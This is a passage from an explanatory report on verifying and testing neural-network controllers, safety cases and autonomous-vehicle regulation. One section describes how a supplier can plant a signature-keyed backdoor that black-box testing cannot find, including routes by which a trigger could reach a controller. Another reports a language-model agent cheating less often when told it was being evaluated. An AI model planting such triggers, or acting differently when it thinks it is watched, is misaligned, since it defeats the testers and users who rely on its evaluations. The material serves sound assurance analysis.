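If every calculated set stays within the permitted range, the requirement holds for all starting states, including the infinitely many that nobody simulated. If a set crosses the limit, the controller may fail, or the set may cross only because it is larger than the true one. The result is then "unknown" unless the tool finds an actual run that fails.

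The toy plant from the first section shows why the sets grow. Controller A corrects half of the error at each step. Suppose the error starts between 0.9 and 1.1, so the first action is between −0.55 and −0.45. Adding the two ranges gives a new error between 0.35 and 0.65, although the true range is 0.45 to 0.55. The addition pairs the largest error with the smallest correction, which never occur together. After four steps, the calculated range is about −0.44 to 0.57, while the true one is 0.056 to 0.069. The error is below 0.1 for every start, but the calculated range is too wide to prove it.

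Splitting the starting range into 17 equal pieces and treating each one separately is enough to prove it. But 17 pieces along each of four state variables would make 83,521 boxes. Good tools therefore also track how the command depends on the state, which tightens the sets and reduces the need for splitting.

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for such proofs. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, and the plants had at most 12 state variables. The table gives the time in seconds that each tool took to prove the requirement. A dash means no listed result.

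| Benchmark | Neurons | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 100 | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Simple car reaching a target | 500 | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 128 | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 128 | 4 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
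| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 192 | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | – | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 4 | not proved | – | – | not proved |

Network size is only part of the difficulty. The two obstacle-avoiding networks have the same number of neurons, but CORA took about 180 times as long on the one with standard training. The other was trained on sets of states instead of single points, which made its behaviour easier to bound. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting box into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting box 100 times narrower in each of six variables. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty with the spacecraft mainly to its requirement, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft.

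Progress on larger networks has been slow. *ARCH-COMP21 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2021) already included the 500-neuron car controller among its benchmarks. Judging by its layer sizes, the docking network has about 67,000 weights, half as many as the smallest controller in the fuzzing study described earlier. These tools are far from being able to produce proofs for a language model that controls a humanoid.

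The verification tools also rely on ordinary testing. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none fails. CROWN-Reach simulated a single corner of the starting box and showed in 1.2 seconds that one double-pendulum controller breaks its requirement. It needed 67 seconds to prove a different requirement for another double-pendulum controller.

### Why the proof still depends on the plant model

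Step 3 uses the plant's equations, so the proof covers only a plant that obeys them. In the competition's airplane benchmark, the mass, the strength of gravity and the main moments of inertia all equal 1. A proof for that model wouldn't apply to any real aircraft. A tool can allow for an uncertain mass by treating it as a range, but this makes the sets larger and the proof harder.

Even a small change in the model can reverse the result of verification. In the single-pendulum benchmark, the angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The fourth tool, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously. With the same network and pendulum equations, it found a starting state from which the pendulum enters the range too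 late. An engineer relying on the proof would therefore have to check that the product's chip holds each command for 0.05 seconds.

Cameras are a bigger obstacle because a proof needs a formula for the sensor readings in each state, and nobody has an exact one for the image of a cluttered kitchen. For plants with simple sensors, a proof can apply to the real system under the same conditions as a simulated pass. Its advantage over testing is that it covers every permitted starting state. A proof is therefore worth attempting for a small network with a trusted plant model, especially since most of the proofs in the table took less than a minute and a developer can repeat them after each retraining.

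### Counting active neurons

Measuring internal coverage takes less computation than a proof. Software testers have long recorded what share of a program's lines their tests execute. Neuron coverage applies this idea to networks by measuring the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set threshold in at least one test.

Low coverage shows that the tests never exercised part of the network, but high coverage is much less informative. A few tests may activate each of ten neurons at least once, but those neurons can be on or off in up to 1,024 combinations, and the controller may fail in only one of them.

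The evidence is mixed on whether coverage helps find failures. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated test suites for image-processing networks while deliberately raising neuron coverage. Suites with higher coverage found fewer defects and contained images that were less natural. However, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had better results with FalsifAI, a search tool for neural controllers in closed loops. It prioritizes inputs that raise time-based coverage measures, such as whether a neuron stays active for a given duration. In more than 12,000 runs on 18 networks, it outperformed two established search tools.

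These results are compatible, because FalsifAI still uses robustness to guide the search and adds coverage to spread it out. Neither study shows how to turn a coverage figure into a failure rate. A tester with access to the network can reasonably use coverage to choose the next test, but shouldn't present 95 percent coverage as evidence that the controller is safe.

### A trigger that no practical test can find

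The failures described so far were accidents of training, but a supplier can also plant one deliberately. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a supplier can add a hidden trigger to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) so that no efficient black-box test finds it.

The method uses digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. The supplier keeps the secret key for making signatures and modifies the model to check whether certain digits of each input form a valid signature for the rest. The model gives the answer the supplier wants if the signature is valid, and the same answer as the original model otherwise. In the paper's example, a bank buys a loan-approval model, and the supplier secretly sells applicants a tiny change to their application that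 guarantees approval.

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. If that requires about $2^{128}$ guesses, it would take roughly $10^{22}$ years at a billion tests per second. Smarter searches don't help, because robustness doesn't indicate whether a guess is close.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Forging a signature is infeasible, which cryptographers widely believe but haven't proved.
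- The tester has limited computing power and doesn't have the key.
- The tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs.
- Someone can later put the exact trigger into the model's input.

The last assumption matters most for a controller. The proof concerns classifiers, but a supplier could add the same kind of check to a controller network. The trigger would then have to pass through the sensors unaltered. A signature takes hundreds of bits, while one reading of the magnet's height might supply 12, and noise would scramble the lowest of them. A camera image contains enough bits, but lenses and noise change the exact pixel values. Map updates, wireless commands and messages from other vehicles arrive exactly as sent, so they are a more plausible route for a trigger. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier should first check which digital inputs outsiders can influence.

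For such a buyer, passed tests are evidence only about accidental failures. Reading the weights might expose the signature check, since the proof for this method doesn't cover a tester who can read them. But Goldwasser and colleagues give constructions for two simple types of network in which even someone with all the weights and training data can't efficiently detect the trigger. In these constructions, the supplier runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and manipulates only the program's random numbers. The proofs also assume that certain further mathematical problems are hard, and it remains open whether the same can be done with other popular training methods.

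The known remedies are partial. The supplier can prove that it ran the agreed training correctly, but the proof takes much more computation than the training and doesn't suit a buyer who also depends on the supplier's expertise. The buyer can train the network a little further, but the signature-based trigger can survive that. Adding random noise to the inputs can destroy a trigger if the buyer knows how much the trigger changes them, but a supplier who knows about the noise can design a trigger that survives it. The noise also makes a controller's steering less accurate.

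Even without a planted trigger, a controller may behave differently in tests if it is a general-purpose model that can recognise them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers pre-release tests of language models. In one of these, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of episodes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That alone doesn't show that its behaviour changed. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a small experiment, which peralice calls very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the task measured behaviour. These results concern language-model agents and don't show whether the same happens in plant control. The worry is reasonable for tests like the humanoid one,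 where the model sees simulated images, but hardly for the magnet's network, which receives only a few numbers.

### Limits that reviewers can't see

A separate limit can keep a bad command from reaching the plant, whatever caused it. Simulink's standard blocks include a saturation block, which keeps a signal within set values, and a rate limiter, which caps how fast the signal can change.

Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, looked for such blocks in 31 models with traditional controllers and 31 with AI-enabled ones. They found blocks from this category in 10 of the traditional controllers (32.3 percent) and 4 of the AI-enabled ones (12.9 percent). They explain the difference by saying that developers of AI-enabled controllers handle limits during training, for example by penalising large commands,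 so nothing in the finished model shows the limit.

The difference comes entirely from 23 AI-enabled controllers that use the same standard reinforcement learning wrapper, none of which have a limiting block. Four of the other eight AI-enabled controllers do have one, a larger share than among the traditional controllers. The study is therefore weak evidence about learned controllers in general, though it is good evidence about those that use this common wrapper.

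A controller without such a block may still have a limit. None of the six controllers based on model predictive control has the block, but this method plans commands by solving an optimisation problem that usually includes the limits. The spacecraft network in the verification competition has a soft limit built into its output formula. Such a limit holds for every input, but a reviewer has to open the network to find it. A training penalty is much weaker, because it only discourages large commands in situations like those in training.

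Reviewers may also fail to notice that a limit is missing. Yusuf and Gaaloul showed screenshots of 12 models to 13 people with experience in controller design. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated limiting blocks as more essential in the AI-enabled controllers (3.1) than in the traditional ones (2.5), although fewer AI-enabled controllers contain them. The researchers suspect that participants mistook other signal-processing blocks for limits. Only five of the 13 recognised a steam condenser's neural controller as AI-enabled. The survey is small, and screenshots show less than the models do, but the results are a reason not to rely on a visual check.

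A reviewer should instead ask where the system enforces each limit, and then test that place with commands beyond the limit. The easiest limit to check is one outside the network. For the magnet, it takes one line:

```
current = min(max(command, -1), 4)
```

This line works for a network of any size, needs no change after retraining, and enforces the limits even if the supplier planted a trigger in the network. But zero amperes is within the limits, so the network could still drop the magnet. Preventing that requires a monitor and a fallback controller like those described earlier.

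## Test results in safety cases and regulation

An authority deciding whether to approve a learned controller needs to know what the passed tests imply about the product. A safety case sets this out with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, the evidence, and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

### A safety case for the magnet

The maker of the magnet that carries a part through a gap with 0.1 of clearance on each side might claim that the part won't touch the sides in at least 99 percent of runs. The evidence might be 299 random simulated runs in which the magnet stayed within 0.075 of its reference. By the zero-failure formula, this supports a failure rate of at most 1 percent, but only for the simulated magnet and for inputs drawn the same way. Extending the result to the product requires four more claims.

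| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test inputs cover real use | Recordings of the reference signals that operators send | A recording with two jumps in one second, when every test left at least three seconds between jumps |
| The plant model is adequate | Paired runs in which the real and simulated heights differ by at most 0.015 | A real run that differs from the simulated one by 0.03 |
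| The output range implies safety | The calculation 0.1 − 0.01 (sensor error) − 0.015 (simulation error) = 0.075 | A part that hits the side because it hangs crooked, although the magnet stays in range |
| The tested system is the deployed one | Identical weights, and the closest passes repeated on the product's chip | A retrained network, or a chip that computes commands too late |

The maker can repair some of these defeats with little work. If the real and simulated heights can differ by 0.03, the permitted error falls from 0.075 to 0.06, and the maker can check the recorded traces against the new limit without new simulations. If operators send inputs that no test included, the maker needs new runs or a device that blocks those inputs. If the network has changed, none of the 299 runs count, and the maker has to start again.

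The doubts also add up. If the maker is 95 percent sure of the statistical result and of each of the four sub-claims, the five doubts of 5 percent can total 25 percent, so the maker may be only 75 percent sure of the overall claim. A million more simulations would remove only the doubt about the statistical result.

### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators of self-driving cars have recently built their rules around safety cases. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis, and *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026) explains how they differ legally. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it and is for places such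 as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to use it.

Regulation 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

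Both texts require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft global text contains no quantitative performance requirements. One of the draft's rules is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. A tester still has to turn this rule into output ranges, and the manufacturer has to argue that those ranges are strict enough.

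Regulation 185 treats test inputs similarly. Under its main paragraphs, quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer must explain how its scenarios give "reasonable coverage" of the operating conditions and their boundaries, and which metrics and targets it used to decide what is reasonable. Assessors then check whether virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Since real-world tests are one of the three required kinds, the quoted paragraphs don't support Foretellix's conclusion that miles driven don't count as evidence. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage. The paragraphs also set no minimum coverage, so two manufacturers can meet their own targets with very different test suites.

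Simulation is a required part of the evidence, and the manufacturer has to show that its simulator is credible. Elliot London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, lists the requirements in the draft global text. Manufacturers must describe each simulator's purpose, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The required quality depends on the risk, but the text sets no accuracy threshold. Applied to the magnet, such a rule would require the maker to state and justify the figure of 0.015 but would set no limit on its size. London thinks the threshold is missing because a simulator's accuracy depends so much on how its user sets it up.

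Regulators are still working on how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation, summarises several papers from October 2026 meetings. Japan is concerned about cars that use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions, because it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, reproduce its behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Its paper proposes identifying the issues before amending the rules. A British paper lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment, and assessments that have no matching requirement.

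### Physical tests under EU law

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and these are stricter about physical tests. According to the text on EUR-Lex, approval "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road, leaving out only those that fall outside the car's operating conditions. Some of the tests come with numbers:

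- The car must keep its lane for at least five minutes, including when another vehicle drives close beside it.
- It must avoid a pedestrian who crosses at 5 km/h and a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h.
- It must avoid hitting a car in front that brakes to a standstill at 6 metres per second squared or more.
- It must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid.

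The authority chooses which combinations of speed, road curvature and other parameters to test, so the manufacturer can't tune its car to a known list of cases. The manufacturer also has to convince the authority that the car stays under control in untested conditions.

The numbers describe the car's task and the test conditions. The manufacturer chooses how far simulated results may differ from real ones and must justify that tolerance for each test objective. It must also store every simulator version that produced evidence, record the data used to calibrate the simulator, and be able to rerun random simulations with identical results.

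Besides keeping records, the manufacturer must choose its validation scenarios so that the simulator performs the same way in scenarios outside that set. No finite number of comparisons can guarantee this. In the pedestrian experiment described earlier, simulated and real paths differed greatly even within a single junction.

Until 2026, the EU let manufacturers register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit for cars that park themselves, and adds tests for them. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and the car may not drive faster than 30 km/h. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user the car can detect, and several collision tests use an object of that size. If a manufacturer specified an adult, those tests wouldn't include a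 small child unless the authority asked for one.

### Where a simulation can stand in for a test

The UN rules on automatic emergency braking go further than the rules on driverless cars in accepting virtual tests. A change to the regulation for cars permits virtual testing as an alternative to physical testing (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R152*, 2024). A UN working party adopted a similar change for heavy vehicles in June 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R131*, 2025). Emergency braking is a good place to start using virtual tests, because the task is narrow and a few track tests can show whether the simulated car brakes like the real one.

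Under Regulation 185, some of the authority's confirmatory tests, which are meant to verify the manufacturer's evidence, may be virtual. According to a proposal summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor may run a test in simulation if it is within the simulator's scope. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, the test can expose a wrongly reported result or a badly chosen scenario, but not an error in the simulator, because both runs contain the same error.

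Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also accepts simulated results. Under its protocol (Euro NCAP, 2025), manufacturers upload simulation data, and Euro NCAP rejects physically impossible values, such as accelerations never seen in real tests. This check catches gross errors but misses small ones, such as a simulated tyre with slightly too much grip.

Two international standards help manufacturers argue that a car is safe. Neither provides approval for a car or sets a general tolerance for simulator error. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs although nothing in the system has broken, for example when low sun blinds a camera and the car doesn't detect a pedestrian. Circumstances like the low sun are called triggering conditions. Engineers look for unknown hazardous situations and reduce the risk from known ones. The standard allows simulation as one of several methods. EU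 rules require assessors of automated cars to know an earlier edition of the standard.

ISO 34502 describes how to choose scenarios. It sorts the causes of trouble into perception (such as fog), traffic (such as a car cutting in) and vehicle control (such as ice). Its users then identify which crashes are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This helps support the sub-claim about inputs, and a proposal on GlobalAutoRegs names the standard as a basis for assessing scenario coverage. But a list of foreseeable scenarios is not evidence that the simulator running them is accurate.

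### Why code coverage says little about a network

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States accept the software standard DO-178C. Under this standard, engineers write down what the software must do and derive tests from each requirement, including tests with abnormal inputs. They then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code those tests executed. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

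This works well for hand-written software, where different behaviour usually comes from different lines of code. A simple neural network runs the same few lines for every input:

```
for each neuron:
    total = bias
    for each input:
        total = total + weight * input
    output = max(total, 0)
```

A single test executes every line of the controller's code, and would still do so if an engineer replaced the weights with those of a network that drops the magnet. The weights determine the behaviour, and the program treats them as data. Tests based on requirements still make sense, since a tester can check whether the magnet settles without knowing the code. But coverage no longer shows what those tests missed. DO-178C also calls for engineers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can say which requirement a single weight serves.

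EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has been developing an alternative called learning assurance. Under its March 2024 guidance, developers define the operating conditions, show that the training data represent them, and verify the network after training and again on the aircraft's hardware. The first two steps support the sub-claim about inputs, and the last supports the claim that the tested system is the deployed one. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with a human and leaves learning by trial and error to a later edition, so it doesn't yet suit many learned controllers.

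In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for more detailed specifications and consulted on it until February 2026. The proposal isn't an accepted way to get approval until EASA adopts it. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It was still a draft in 2025.

### What Waymo's record adds

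Evidence from use avoids some of the problems of evidence from tests, because the inputs are real and nobody has to defend the accuracy of a simulated plant. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the largest record of this kind in the United States. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

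This is strong evidence because it comes from a very large number of real trips and the difference is far too big to be chance. But the analysis is Waymo's own, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. Human crash rates vary with the road, time of day and city, and many minor human crashes are never reported to the police.

Waymo suspended freeway rides in November 2026 after several of its cars entered a construction closure. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted.

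The suspension and the low crash rate are compatible. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anything may endanger road workers, but it does not add to the number of injury crashes. An average can also hide a weakness in one situation. Suppose the driverless cars had 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 1,000. That is an 82 percent reduction, even if ten of the 180 happened in a situation that people handle without trouble. A regulator therefore has good reason to restrict freeway driving even if the cars are much safer than people overall.

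Even this much driving provides little evidence about the rarest outcomes. In recent years, about 1.2 people have died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the zero-failure formula, 270 million miles without a fatal crash would give a 95 percent upper limit of about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, barely below the human figure.

Before release, a tester can stage as many construction closures as they need without endangering anyone, including kinds that a fleet would rarely meet. The EU's list of on-road tests, for instance, includes access restrictions and roadworks marked by signs and cones. But a tester can only stage what somebody has thought of, and passing one arrangement of cones doesn't show that a car will handle another. The November incidents don't show what Waymo had tested beforehand.

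The UN rules require both kinds of evidence. After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars, report safety-relevant events and use the findings to update their list of hazards. Near misses could provide warnings sooner than crashes because they are more frequent. A European Commission study summarised on GlobalAutoRegs tested possible warning measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This result is encouraging, but recognising a crash in a recording is easier than predicting how many crashes a fleet will have from its near misses.

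### Simulation or independent physical tests

Those who want to give simulation more weight argue that physical tests can't cover enough. Road tests need the enormous distances described earlier and put other people at risk. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a simulator can repeat a dangerous situation exactly, and many copies can run at once. In 2023, the carmakers' international association, OICA, supported using simulation to approve emergency brakes, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

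Germany's representative replied that regulators would then have to discuss methods, metrics and the number of repetitions. Much of that discussion is still open. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a UN workshop on virtual testing in May 2026 had yet to agree on safety margins, uncertainties and levels of credibility. They concluded that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing.

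Those who want physical tests argue that a simulator contains only what its makers know about. In its guidance on testing automated driving, the University of York accepts simulation for showing that a car copes with known triggering conditions, but considers it less suitable for unknown ones. It concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Such tests can reveal problems like the one in the pedestrian experiment, where the real car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

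A manufacturer that chooses its own scenarios, simulator and tolerance has many opportunities to favour its own car, even unintentionally. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for interpreting the UN rules, would let assessors request scenarios that the manufacturer left out and vary the starting conditions and ranges of those it included. The EU rules already let the authority choose the test parameters.

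Both sides are partly right, because a few physical tests can check a simulator but can't establish a low failure rate. Suppose an authority picks 25 of a manufacturer's simulated passes at random and repeats them on a track. If the real car would fail 20 percent of those tests, the authority has a 99.6 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, but if it would fail 1 percent, the chance is only 22 percent. The check is still worth requiring because it tests the sub-claim that more simulation can't support and, at the pace of the pedestrian experiment, takes about a day on the track. The authority should draw the sample itself, after the manufacturer has submitted its results.
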